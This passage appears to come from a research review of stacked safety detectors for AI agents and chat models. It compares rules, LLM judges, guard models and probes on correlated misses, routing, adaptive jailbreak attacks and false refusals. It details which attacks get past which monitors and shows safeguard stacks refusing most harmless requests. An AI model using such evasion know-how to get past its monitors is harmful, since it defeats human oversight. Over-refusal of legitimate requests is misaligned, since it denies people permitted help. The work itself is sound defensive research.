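If an answer of "review" counts as a catch, Haiku and Opus each miss 59 of the 560 actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, they would share about six (1.1% of the actions), but they share 29 (5.2%). The rules are slightly less accurate than either judge and miss 13.4% of the actions, but they share only seven misses with Opus (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected if the misses were independent. Of the 59 actions that Opus misses, Haiku catches 30 and the rules catch 52.

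The same pattern appears across all the pairs. This table uses the strict count, in which "review" is a miss because nothing has stopped the action:

| Stack | Joint misses (of 560) | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Haiku + Sonnet | 52 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 + Haiku | 31 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
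| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Rules + Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 14 | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules + all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Any two judges together protect about as well as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules combined with one judge protect as well as 1.86 to 2.09. The median error correlation is 0.43 for the judge pairs and 0.01 for the rule-and-judge pairs. All six correlations between judges are statistically significant, but none of the four correlations between the rules and a judge are. Yang resampled the cases to get 95% intervals, and no interval for a rule-and-judge pair overlapped one for a judge pair. A more conservative method produced overlaps in 2 of the 24 comparisons.

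Choosing judges from different companies helps very little. Pairs that include GPT-5.5 score slightly higher than the all-Claude pairs, but the comparison is confounded because GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older collection with larger batches and no record of the prompt. Yang therefore added a DeepSeek judge and ran it on two of the three sets of actions. Paired with each of the other four judges, it gives 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as the all-Claude pairs. Paired with the rules, it gives 1.83. Batching is also unlikely to have caused the overlap between judges, since the DeepSeek judge overlapped with the Claude judges even though it received one action per request and they received ten.

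The difference between judge pairs and rule pairs is more stable than the error rates of the individual judges. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Claude models, Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21 under the lenient count, and its false alarms rose from 4 to 76. But the judge pairs still scored lower than the rule pairs under the strict count, at 1.20 to 1.37 layers compared with 1.88 to 2.18.

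### How far the split extends

A correlation near zero does not prove that two detectors miss independently, and Yang's formal test did not establish independence either. The test used the odds ratio, which equals 1 when two detectors' misses have no association. Before running it, Yang decided to count a pair as near enough to independent if the whole 90% interval lay between 0.5 and 2. After Yang corrected for testing four rule-and-judge pairs, none passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval under the lenient count is wide, from 0.31 to 10.02, because they jointly miss only two actions. The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong association in some pairs.

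A bigger concern is that the AgentTrust project developed its rules using most of the harmful actions in the test. Of the 560 harmful actions, 129 come from the set that the project used to tune its rules. Another 344 come from a set that it wrote later, adding a rule whenever a case exposed a gap. The rules miss about 6% of each set. Those additions do not explain the split between layers, because using the rules as they stood beforehand barely changes the layer counts on the later set.

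The remaining 87 harmful actions involve cloud services, databases, software packages and similar areas that the default rules do not target, and the rules miss 52.9% of them. Pairs of the rules and a judge still score 1.75 to 2.05 layers, but a detector this weak raises the lowest possible score to between 1.54 and 1.73, so most of that score is guaranteed. Pairs of judges score 1.26 to 1.62, and all the intervals for the two groups overlap. An operator with such traffic can expect the rules to let through about half of what the judge misses, even if their errors are fully independent.

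Yang also tried RedCode, a collection of risky code from another research team. On the 558 snippets that all three Claude judges answered, the rules miss 77% and the judges miss 60% to 73%. Some of these misses may be warnings, because Yang treated every snippet as one to block and counted "warn" as a miss. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge score 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main data. Pairs of judges score 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlap with the judges less than the judges overlap with each other, but they are far from independent of the judges.

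Judges miss some of the same actions partly because those actions are hard for every judge, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. To estimate this effect, Yang grouped the actions by how many detectors outside each pair of judges had missed them. Difficulty measured this way accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which detectors measure it and how "review" counts. That range is too wide to show whether the judges also share a specific blind spot. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, do not seem to explain the overlap, because pairs of judges jointly missed them less often than other harmful actions.

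Nobody adapted the attacks to the detectors in any of these tests, so the layer counts describe fixed collections of actions and don't show how the detectors would perform against an attacker who looks for actions they all miss. The rules and the three main sets come from reports on AgentTrust by Yang, who is also the study's only author. The full table of verdicts is public, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they have to ask for the case texts and prompts. The study has only one usable rule set and no trained classifier, so it in effect compares one set of regular expressions with several chat models.

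### What a detector adds to an existing stack

An operator who already runs some detectors needs to know how many of the remaining misses a new one would catch. The three Claude judges jointly miss 32 harmful actions under the strict count. Adding GPT-5.5 catches 13 of them, and adding the rules catches 28.

Yang repeated this calculation for each of the four possible three-judge stacks and added up the results. An action can count up to four times in these sums, so they are useful only for comparing one addition with another:

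| Addition to three judges | Its own miss rate | New catches, "review" as missed | New catches, "review" as caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rules with a cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge (average) | 13.3% | 22 | 21 |
| A 50-pattern blocklist | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

(The miss rates are from the strict count.)

The rules and the average judge have almost the same miss rate, but the rules add about four times as many catches under the strict count. The cloud pack, a set of extra rules for cloud services, cuts the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but adds nothing to the stack. On the 87 less familiar actions, all four judges already catch every action that the rules catch only with the pack. The blocklist misses six in seven harmful actions but catches a few that the judges miss. An operator who selected additions by their separate miss rates would choose the cloud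 pack and gain no protection from it.

The cloud pack also shows a weakness of the layer count. With the pack installed, the count for the rules and Haiku falls from 1.76 to 1.56 on the less familiar actions, although they jointly miss the same seven actions. The pack catches some actions that only the rules had missed, so joint misses make up a larger share of the rules' remaining misses. An operator comparing stacks should therefore also look at the number of joint misses. Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant, since this is one pack with fewer than twenty newly caught actions.

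The same thing happens with trained detectors. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five text detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text from web pages, such as comments, emails, image captions and buttons. Based on the published rates, PromptArmor, which is GPT-4o prompted as a judge, caught 274 of the malicious texts. DataSentinel, an LLM that its developers fine-tuned in a simulated contest with an attacker, caught 180. Meta's PromptGuard caught 92, and the other two detectors caught none.

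Adding PromptGuard to PromptArmor would catch 23 more attacks, while adding DataSentinel would catch only 12 or 13 more. Seventeen of PromptGuard's 23 are image captions that manipulate the agent without giving an explicit instruction, and no other detector caught any caption of that kind. Calculated from the same totals, PromptArmor's errors have a correlation of about 0.69 with DataSentinel's and 0.34 with PromptGuard's.

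This agrees with Yang's finding that a detector's own miss rate poorly predicts what it adds. It also hints that a small classifier overlaps with a judge less than another LLM does. The correlations are not comparable with Yang's, because the web attacks range from ones that nearly every working detector catches to ones that nearly all miss, and this range alone raises phi.

Adding a detector that reads screenshots may help more than adding any second text detector. All five text detectors together caught three of the 216 malicious pop-ups, while GPT-4o caught 163 when Liu and colleagues gave it a screenshot of the page. But the text detectors did best on forms with hidden instructions that the attacker had designed to blend into the page. Liu and colleagues combined detectors only within each type, text or image, so it is unknown how many attacks a mix of the two would catch. Both types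 miss some attacks, including changes to a page's pixels that a person would not notice.

An ablation switches detectors on and off to measure the coverage they add. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) added two detectors to the 26 regular-expression detectors in prompt-shield, an open-source tool that Munirathinam maintains. One compares the input with a list of known attack phrases, allowing for synonyms and extra words. The other looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document, which may indicate inserted text, and ignores inputs of fewer than 100 tokens.

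| Test set | Attacks caught by the rule pack | With phrase matching | With style detector | False alarms from the rule pack | With phrase matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 | 1 | 0 of 56 | 0 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 | 978 | no harmless cases | |
| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 | 44 | 44 | 56 of 176 | 56 |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 | 17 | 11 of 97 | 14 |
| Synthetic documents | 24 of 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
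| NotInject | no attacks | | | 3 of 339 | 13 |

Phrase matching catches 13 more attacks on the deepset prompts, which consist largely of paraphrased attacks, and almost no more on LLMail-Inject, where the rules missed only 22. Over all six sets, it catches 22 more attacks and raises 13 more false alarms. On the synthetic documents, each of the two new detectors catches all six attacks that the rules miss, so once one is installed, the other catches no more of them. Testing each detector separately against the rule pack would have made both seem worth installing.

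These gains were measured against a stack of rules alone. Munirathinam had switched off the tool's own DeBERTa classifier, so it is unclear whether phrase matching would catch anything new in a stack that already has a classifier or a judge. The improvement from Yang's cloud pack, for example, disappears once judges are present.

Munirathinam also tested the tool on 50 new template-generated documents, 30 of which contain attacks in the same tone as the surrounding text. The style detector caught none of the 30, and the full stack, again without the classifier, caught 22. Munirathinam reads this gap as support for combining detectors, but the other detectors must have caught all 22. The style detector also flagged two of the 20 harmless documents, and the full stack raised two false alarms in total. Removing the style detector would therefore probably have avoided both without missing any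 more attacks.

### Counting "review"

GPT-5.5 is the judge that answered "review" on 47 harmful actions. The other judges did so on 2 to 17 and the rules on 3. This one difference in habit accounts for all five reversals between the lenient and the strict count:

| Result | "Review" as caught | "Review" as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Error correlation between GPT-5.5 and each other judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
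| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions that GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Layers for pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

GPT-5.5 seems exceptionally accurate under the lenient count, and its errors seem unlike the other judges', because it passes many of the hard actions to a person. Eight of the 21 actions it appears to add are ones it passed on in this way. The all-Claude pairs stay at roughly 1.2 to 1.3 layers under both counts, so the strict count also halves the apparent benefit of mixing vendors. The 12 comparisons in the third row use the 344 harmful actions that the project wrote after its tuning set. The advantage did not hold for the 87 less familiar actions, where the rules and a judge did significantly better in at most one of 12 comparisons.

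"Reversed" overstates some of these changes. GPT-5.5 has the lowest miss rate of the four judges even under the strict count, followed by Opus at 10.9%. The ranking of whole stacks reverses more clearly. Under the lenient count, the four judges together miss five actions and the rules combined with Opus miss seven. Under the strict count, the four judges miss 19 and the rules with Opus still miss seven.

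Most deployments probably fall between the two counts, because reviewers approve some actions that they should stop. If reviewers stop a share $r$ of the harmful actions that GPT-5.5 escalates, its effective miss rate is

$$\frac{8 + 47(1-r)}{560}$$

since it also let eight harmful actions through without asking anyone. With $r$ at one half the rate is 5.6%. Yang has no data on reviewers, so an operator would have to measure $r$ separately. It may well fall as the number of escalations grows and reviewers get tired.

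### Combining rules and false alarms

Added catches are worth little if they bring many more false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested two rules for combining verdicts, with five detectors for text and five for images. Here are the results as counts, calculated from their rates:

| | Text attacks caught (of 991) | Text false alarms (of 2,707) | Image attacks caught (of 2,022) | Image false alarms (of 948) |
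|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 274 | 3 | 771 | 2 |
| Any one fires | 305 | 46 | 1,006 | 131 |
| Majority | 58 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues say that flagging an input when any one detector fires improves detection, with "slightly higher" false-alarm rates. On text, this rule catches 31 more attacks than the judge alone and raises 43 more false alarms. If one text in a thousand were malicious, precision would fall from about 20% for the judge to 1.8% for the rule, though the judge's figure is based on only three false alarms. On images, the rule makes a larger absolute gain, catching 235 more attacks, but it wrongly flags 14% of harmless images.

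The text detectors often catch the same attacks, but no two of them flagged the same harmless text, which is the reverse of what an operator wants. Their separate catches add up to 546 but cover only 305 different attacks, while their separate false alarms add up to 46, the same as the stack's total.

The false alarm rate is higher per page than per comment. Flagging a comment when any detector fires produces false alarms on 2.5% of harmless comments, and the comment pages in the test have 6.7 comments on average. If the false alarms are independent, about 15.5% of harmless pages would have at least one comment flagged.

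The majority rule fails for a simpler reason. Two of the five text detectors caught no attacks, so the rule catches an attack only when the other three all agree. The failure is due more to including those two detectors than to majority voting itself. A fairer test would remove them and require two of the remaining three to agree.

Yang's layer counts cover only misses, but some of the data show how false alarms combine. On 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raise 17 false alarms and share six of them, so together they flag 28 actions, or 11.4%. The shared false alarms are mostly ordinary network and monitoring commands that look like an attacker probing a system or sending data out. The other four judges each share at most one false alarm with the rules, so each of those pairs raises almost as many false alarms as its two detectors do separately. The pair that best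 reduces misses is one of these, and its false-alarm rate is therefore close to the highest possible for its two detectors. Yang does not test whether combining the rules with a judge works better than a judge alone at the same false-alarm rate.

### Choosing detectors for each input

Flagging a prompt whenever any detector fires is a crude way to combine detectors with different strengths. In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried choosing detectors separately for each prompt. They built a set of 450 prompts, 255 of them attacks, and ran each detector on all of them. Their "error atlas" plots whether each detector was correct, missed an attack or raised a false alarm on each prompt. Most prompts caused errors in one to three of the eight main detectors, and at least one prompt caused errors in all eight.

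The detectors have different strengths. A fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier catches all 42 attacks that misuse an agent's tools, while GPT-4o as a judge misses nine of them. On 146 attacks hidden in long emails, web pages or code, GPT-4o misses 20 and DeBERTa misses 53. DeBERTa's success is partly due to how readily it flags prompts, including a third of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues give no joint miss rates or error correlations in their main results, so the atlas cannot confirm Yang's layer counts. It does support the more general point that a weaker detector can catch attacks that a judge misses.

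The SCOUT system keeps a record of how each detector did on 400 reference prompts. When a new prompt arrives, SCOUT finds the ten reference prompts most similar to it in structure. A small language model uses the records for those ten to predict which of the seven cheap detectors will be right, and only those detectors run. They vote, and the votes of detectors that did well on similar prompts count more. If the vote is too close, SCOUT sends the prompt to GPT-4o, unless it predicts that GPT-4o will be wrong too.

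| Rule | Attacks missed (of 255) | False alarms (of 195) | Seconds for all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every prompt | 30 | 4 | 656 |
| Majority of the cheap detectors | 64 | 55 | 26 |
| Cascade with equal weights | 20 | 13 | 516 |
| SCOUT | 16 | 14 | 395 |
| SCOUT with one more detector | 22 | 13 | 416 |
| SCOUT with two more detectors | 26 | 10 | 436 |

A majority vote of the seven lightweight detectors does about as well as the DeBERTa classifier alone, which misses 59 attacks and raises 64 false alarms. Five of the seven were trained on the same data, and three of those are simple classifiers that use the same numerical summary of the text. The vote therefore combines fewer than seven independent judgments. Yang found the same problem with panels of judges.

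SCOUT misses 14 fewer attacks than GPT-4o but raises ten more false alarms, so it is right on only four more prompts out of 450. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, its precision would be about 1.3%, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o. These results don't show that SCOUT would catch more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. GPT-4o can also miss fewer attacks by raising more false alarms, without any routing. When Zhang and colleagues gave it five similar labelled examples with each prompt, it missed only 2.7% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 13.3%.

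Most of the reduction in misses also seems to come from using a cascade at all. An ordinary cascade that weights its faster detectors equally misses 20 attacks, and SCOUT misses 16. That difference of four is too small to rely on, particularly as Zhang and colleagues picked SCOUT's threshold on these same 450 prompts. The time saving is more convincing, since SCOUT takes about a quarter less time than that cascade and 40% less than sending every prompt to GPT-4o.

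Adding detectors to SCOUT increases its misses from 16 to 22 and then to 26, while its false alarms fall from 14 to 10. Misses could not rise under the any-one-fires rule, because another detector can only add flags. In a vote, a new detector can tip the result against those that were right, or settle a close vote that would otherwise have been referred to GPT-4o. An operator who uses any form of voting therefore has to retest the whole stack after each addition.

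Zhang and colleagues then ran SCOUT on three other benchmarks without changing its settings. They used the pool with two more detectors and again had GPT-4o as the judge:

| Benchmark | Miss rate, GPT-4o | Miss rate, SCOUT | False-alarm rate, GPT-4o | False-alarm rate, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 4.4% | 2.6% | 16.8% | 3.2% |
| IPI | 14.4% | 12.8% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| IHEval | 0.8% | 13.8% | 37.4% | 17.4% |

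SCOUT improves both error rates only on BIPIA. The cheap detectors had been trained on other examples from BIPIA, and one of them alone beats GPT-4o there. On IPI and IHEval, which were not used to build SCOUT, it lowers one error rate but raises the other. Most of the cheap detectors do little better than chance on IHEval, and routing cannot fix this because SCOUT can only choose among its detectors' verdicts.

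## Tests of the whole stack under attack

Yang and the other researchers who tested combined detectors ran them on fixed inputs. In deployment, an attacker can change a blocked prompt and try again. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, first separately and then as one stack, against an automated attack that adapts its prompts to the defence it faces.

### Seven safeguards and three kinds of prompt

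The safeguards protected two small open-weight models: Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses readily. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack on 100 harmful behaviours for each safeguard and for each model with no safeguard, three times with different random seeds. An attempt counted as a success only if the prompt got past the safeguard and an LLM grader then judged the model's answer harmful.

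Five of the safeguards are detectors. A likelihood filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, a token-anomaly statistic detects unusual tokens, an 8B guard model classifies the exchange, and two probes read the protected model's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. The other two safeguards are a refusal-priming prompt, which changes the model's instructions to make it more likely to refuse, and a perturbation aggregator, which alters several copies of the user's prompt, gets a response to each, and returns one from the majority, whether the majority complied or refused. Neither of these two blocks anything itself.

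This table gives the share of prompts each detector blocked among prompts that the attack had adapted, prompts with one fixed string added to every request, and plain harmful requests.

| Detector | Adapted prompts | Fixed added text | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Middle-layer probe, Vicuna | 0% | 22% | 89% |
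| Middle-layer probe, Llama-2 | 49% | 93% | 94% |
| Early-layer probe, Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe, Llama-2 | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The likelihood filter would seem perfect to a tester who used only the fixed string and useless to one who used either of the other kinds. The first three detectors take only text as input, so their block rates are the same for both models. The probes' rates change with the model, so an operator who changes the protected model must remeasure them.

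With no safeguard, the adaptive attack got a harmful answer from Vicuna on 74% of attempts. The guard model cut this to 3% and the perturbation aggregator to 65%. With each of the other five safeguards, the rate stayed between 72% and 75%. Only one of the seven safeguards was strong against this attack, which limits what the study can show about combining detectors that work.

### Three questions about a stack

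Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who discuss overlapping failures tend to run three questions together:

- If an attacker takes on each safeguard separately, are the same harmful behaviours reachable past both?
- If one prompt goes to two safeguards, do both fail on it?
- If an attacker takes on the assembled stack, how often does something harmful get through?

Suppose the attack gets a certain behaviour past a filter with one prompt and past a probe with a different prompt. Each safeguard may still block the prompt that got past the other. Counting the behaviour as a miss for both would then make the pair look weaker than it is, and the joint-miss formula would not apply, because the two safeguards received different prompts. Testing both prompts on both safeguards could make the pair look stronger than it is, because an attacker who faces the pair might find a third prompt that defeats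 both. Neither test covers what happens when one safeguard changes the text or instructions that another works with.

### Two attacks on a model with no safeguard

Two safeguards attacked separately can fail on the same behaviours simply because those behaviours are easy for the attack to elicit. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much agreement this produces by itself by comparing independent attack runs on Vicuna with no safeguard. The three pairs of runs correlated at 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, for an average of 0.620.

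This control shows that multiplying success rates is misleading here. If the runs were independent, two attacks that each succeed on 74% of behaviours would both succeed on 55% of them. With a correlation of 0.620, they both succeed on about 67%. An operator who multiplied the rates would conclude that a second layer that does nothing stops a quarter of the successful attacks.

Correlations range from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model, and five pairs are above 0.620. The control's three estimates span 0.094, and the median 95% interval for a pair is 0.343 wide, so none of these pairs can be distinguished from the control. The six pairs with the guard model have correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. These are low because the guard model lets so little through that it has hardly any failures to share with another safeguard.

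Alotaibi and Ahmed say that the safeguards do not fail independently, but that the experiment cannot trace the overlap to any particular pairing of mechanisms. The second claim is less informative than it sounds. Outcomes of identical attack runs correlate at only 0.620, so outcomes for two different safeguards could hardly correlate much more strongly. Also, five of the six safeguards in these 15 pairs leave attack success almost unchanged, so attacking any two of those five comes close to attacking the bare model twice. The comparison would look much the same whether or not two effective detectors of the same types miss the same attacks.

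The difficulty of the behaviours explains most of the overlap on Vicuna, an effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. The average correlation across the 15 pairs is 0.585. Adjusting for how often each behaviour succeeded with no safeguard reduces it by 71%, to 0.171. Using a statistical model of difficulty, the estimated share explained by difficulty is 83%. On Llama-2 the adjustment reduces the average by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. Both adjustments are probably too small, because they estimate each behaviour's difficulty from just three undefended runs.

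The control is unreliable on Llama-2. Its three estimates are 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, and the gap between the highest and lowest is larger than any difference between a pair of safeguards and their average. The undefended attack succeeds on only about 15 of 100 behaviours there, so a few behaviours that change outcome between runs can change the correlation a lot. After two runs the control was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run added the two lower estimates, and that conclusion no longer held.

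### Two filters that block nothing

For the question about shared prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from all eight attacks on Vicuna (one against each safeguard and one against the bare model) and gave all 800 to every safeguard. They also gave them to Vicuna with no safeguard:

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked (of 800) | Correlation with no safeguard | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
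| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked nothing, so both returned Vicuna's own answer to all 800 prompts. This gave them a correlation of 1.000, as it would any two switched-off detectors, so the correlation isn't evidence that a text statistic and an activation probe have the same blind spot.

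A tester can spot this trap only by also running the prompts on the unprotected model. In this stack, that comparison also predicts most of the pair results. For the 18 pairs in which at most one safeguard changes how the answer is generated, the pair's correlation is within 0.040 of the lower of its two members' correlations with the unprotected model. The tester therefore learns almost nothing more from the pair correlations than from testing each safeguard alone.

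Using shared prompts also corrects mistakes that arise from attacking each safeguard separately. On Llama-2, most of the perturbation aggregator's apparent harm arose because the attack on it found stronger prompts than the attack on the bare model. The separate attacks succeeded on 50% of behaviours behind the aggregator and 15% with no safeguard. But the prompts from the attack on the aggregator also succeeded 42% of the time against the bare model, compared with 53% behind the aggregator. The prompts from the attack on the bare model succeeded 15% of the time against that model and 17% behind the aggregator. On Vicuna, the separate attacks understated the aggregator's benefit. They showed success falling from 74% with no safeguard to 65% behind the aggregator, whereas on the prompts from the attack on the bare model it fell from 76% to 54%.

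### Blocking what would have failed anyway

A detector can block most attacks and still add almost no protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but its outcomes correlate at 0.965 with those of the bare model, so Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of those 514 prompts anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.520, so many of the prompts it blocked would have worked.

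In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found the same problem on a much newer model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, without any adaptive attacker. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness, keeping the intent the same, then sampled eight answers to each version. Gemma answered 12 of the requests at least once in their most direct wording and 340 in their most indirect. Each of seven detectors had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts.

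Every detector caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. With the indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. Qwen3Guard caught 55% and 26%, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 63% and 55%. Ordinary recall combines both groups, so it includes catches that add no protection because Gemma refused those requests anyway.

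Stacking helped very little once Karne held false alarms constant. The table covers the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their bluntest wording but answered in a softer one:

| Detectors | False-alarm rate | Requests let through (of 344) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1.0% | 153 |
| Best pair, averaging the two scores | 1.0% | 133 |
| All seven stacked | 1.0% | 184 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
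| Best pair, flagging if either fires | 1.8% | 108 |

Loosening the threshold of the single best detector achieves nearly all of the drop from 153 misses to 108. An operator who compared only those two figures would credit the second detector with the whole drop, almost a third of the misses. Averaging scores beat the best single detector for only one of the 21 pairs, so the figure of 133 may be partly luck. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both detectors also missed the same request more often than they would if their misses were independent.

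This set is hard because it contains only requests whose wording had already got past Gemma's refusals, but those are the requests for which an operator needs a detector. The result, obtained with a larger model and better detectors, also supports the doubts about Alotaibi and Ahmed's block rates. It does not show how those detectors would perform against someone actively trying to evade them.

### Attacking the assembled stack

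Both studies show why an operator can't work out a stack's protection from block rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked the stack as a whole. A prompt succeeds against it only if every member lets it through. They compared the result with a prediction from the single tests, namely the share of behaviours on which the separate attacks had beaten every member. These are the success rates on Vicuna, with 300 attempts per row:

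| Stack | Attacked as a whole | Predicted from single tests | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter + token anomaly | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe + priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token anomaly + aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The five stacks without the guard model all let through more attempts than predicted from tests of each member separately. This held in all 15 comparisons within a replicate, and for the six-member stack a gap as large as the one observed would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0018). The pattern was the same for Llama-2, where 6.3% of attempts succeeded against the six-member stack, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

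Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between members of the stack, which don't show up when each is tested alone. That explanation does not fit the pairing of the likelihood filter with the token-anomaly statistic. Neither changes the prompt or the answer, and between them they blocked at most seven of the 800 shared prompts, so they have almost no way to interact. Their gap is still seven points.

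Randomness in the attack is a simpler explanation. The prediction for a pair counts a behaviour only if two separate attack runs both succeeded on it, while the test of the assembled pair needs only one successful run. On the bare model, two runs both succeed on about 67% of behaviours, against 74% for one run. This seven-point gap arises without any safeguards and is about the same as the gap for the real pairs. If difficulty varies between behaviours according to a beta distribution (a standard choice for rates) with the measured success rate and correlation, six runs on the bare model would all succeed on only about 56% of behaviours, so the ten-point gap for the six-member stack can be explained without any interaction.

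Despite this objection, single tests still make a stack look better than it is, and an operator should not combine them this way. But the size of the gap does not measure how much the safeguards interfere with each other. To measure that, a tester would have to compare the gap with the one produced by the same number of runs on the undefended model.

Comparing the stack with its best member avoids the problem, because each behaviour then gets one run on either side. None of the four pairs beat its better member, but the six-member stack allowed about 22 fewer successful attacks in 300 attempts than the aggregator, its best member. The full stack allowed seven successful attacks and the guard model alone nine, a difference far too small to be meaningful. On Llama-2, the full stack allowed none and the guard model four.

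An attack success rate of zero against a whole stack deserves particular suspicion. In an earlier version of the study, the single tests predicted a rate of 19% for the six-member stack, but the attack on the assembled stack failed on all 100 behaviours. Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded at the time that the prediction was too pessimistic, and they now conclude the opposite. Between the versions, they changed how they seeded the attack runs and set the thresholds on outside data instead of on the test's own harmless prompts. With the outside thresholds, attack success against the token-anomaly statistic rose from 35% to 64% in the earlier study. The zero therefore came from a stack with different thresholds, and the attack may also have searched less well.

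### Harmless requests that the stack refuses

The drawback of stacking is much clearer than the benefit. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 100 harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful behaviours, and 400 from OR-Bench, the set of harmless requests that sound harmful. They counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a detector blocked the prompt or Vicuna refused.

| Configuration | Matched prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
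|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Refused by at least one of the seven alone | 60% | 90% |
| All seven assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

Here the interaction between the stack's members is real. The assembled stack refuses every matched prompt that any member refuses alone, plus 23 that no member refuses alone. Randomness in the attack can't explain those 23, because the prompts are the same in every run and no attack searches for them.

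The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator are the most likely cause, because both affect how the answer is generated. Priming makes Vicuna more likely to refuse. The aggregator then runs the primed model on several altered copies of the prompt and returns a refusal if most of the copies produce one. A harmless request that would be answered with either safeguard alone can therefore be refused when both are present. The guard model can't be causing much of this, since the stack still refuses 82% without it.

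Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes read activations that the other safeguards have already altered. This seems inconsistent with their description of the stack, in which both probes run before the priming prompt and the aggregator. Switching off one safeguard at a time in the assembled stack would show which combination causes the damage.

If the members refused harmless prompts independently, the stack would refuse 81% of them. It actually refuses 83%, which is close only by coincidence. The members' separate refusals overlap a good deal, which lowers the total to 60%, and the interactions then raise it to 83%. An operator who saw only the final figure might wrongly conclude that the refusals are independent.

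Adding six safeguards to the guard model lowered successful attacks from nine to seven in 300 attempts but raised false refusals on the matched prompts from 26% to 83%. False refusals would be less common in ordinary traffic, because both harmless sets are designed to resemble harmful requests. The middle-layer probe, for example, flags 1.8% of the general instructions used to set its threshold and 26% of the matched prompts. But a stack that refuses 398 of 400 OR-Bench prompts would be useless to anyone who asks about sensitive subjects for legitimate reasons. Llama-2 can't be used to check the interaction, because it refuses half the matched prompts with no safeguard and all of them behind the full stack.

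### How much depends on the attacker

The guard model's 3% attack success rate applies to only one attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the single-safeguard tests on Vicuna with a second adaptive attack that works differently and tries a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the first. As expected with fewer prompts, it succeeded less often against the bare model, on 22% of attempts instead of 74%. Against the guard model, however, it succeeded on 19%, over six times the first attack's rate.

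An attacker who could use both would have got past the guard model on 64 of 300 attempts, or 21%. The full stack's 2% was measured on the original attack and depends almost entirely on the guard model, so it is presumably specific to that attack too. The finding about pairs of safeguards did carry over: the control was 0.296, and no pair exceeded it by more than 0.030.

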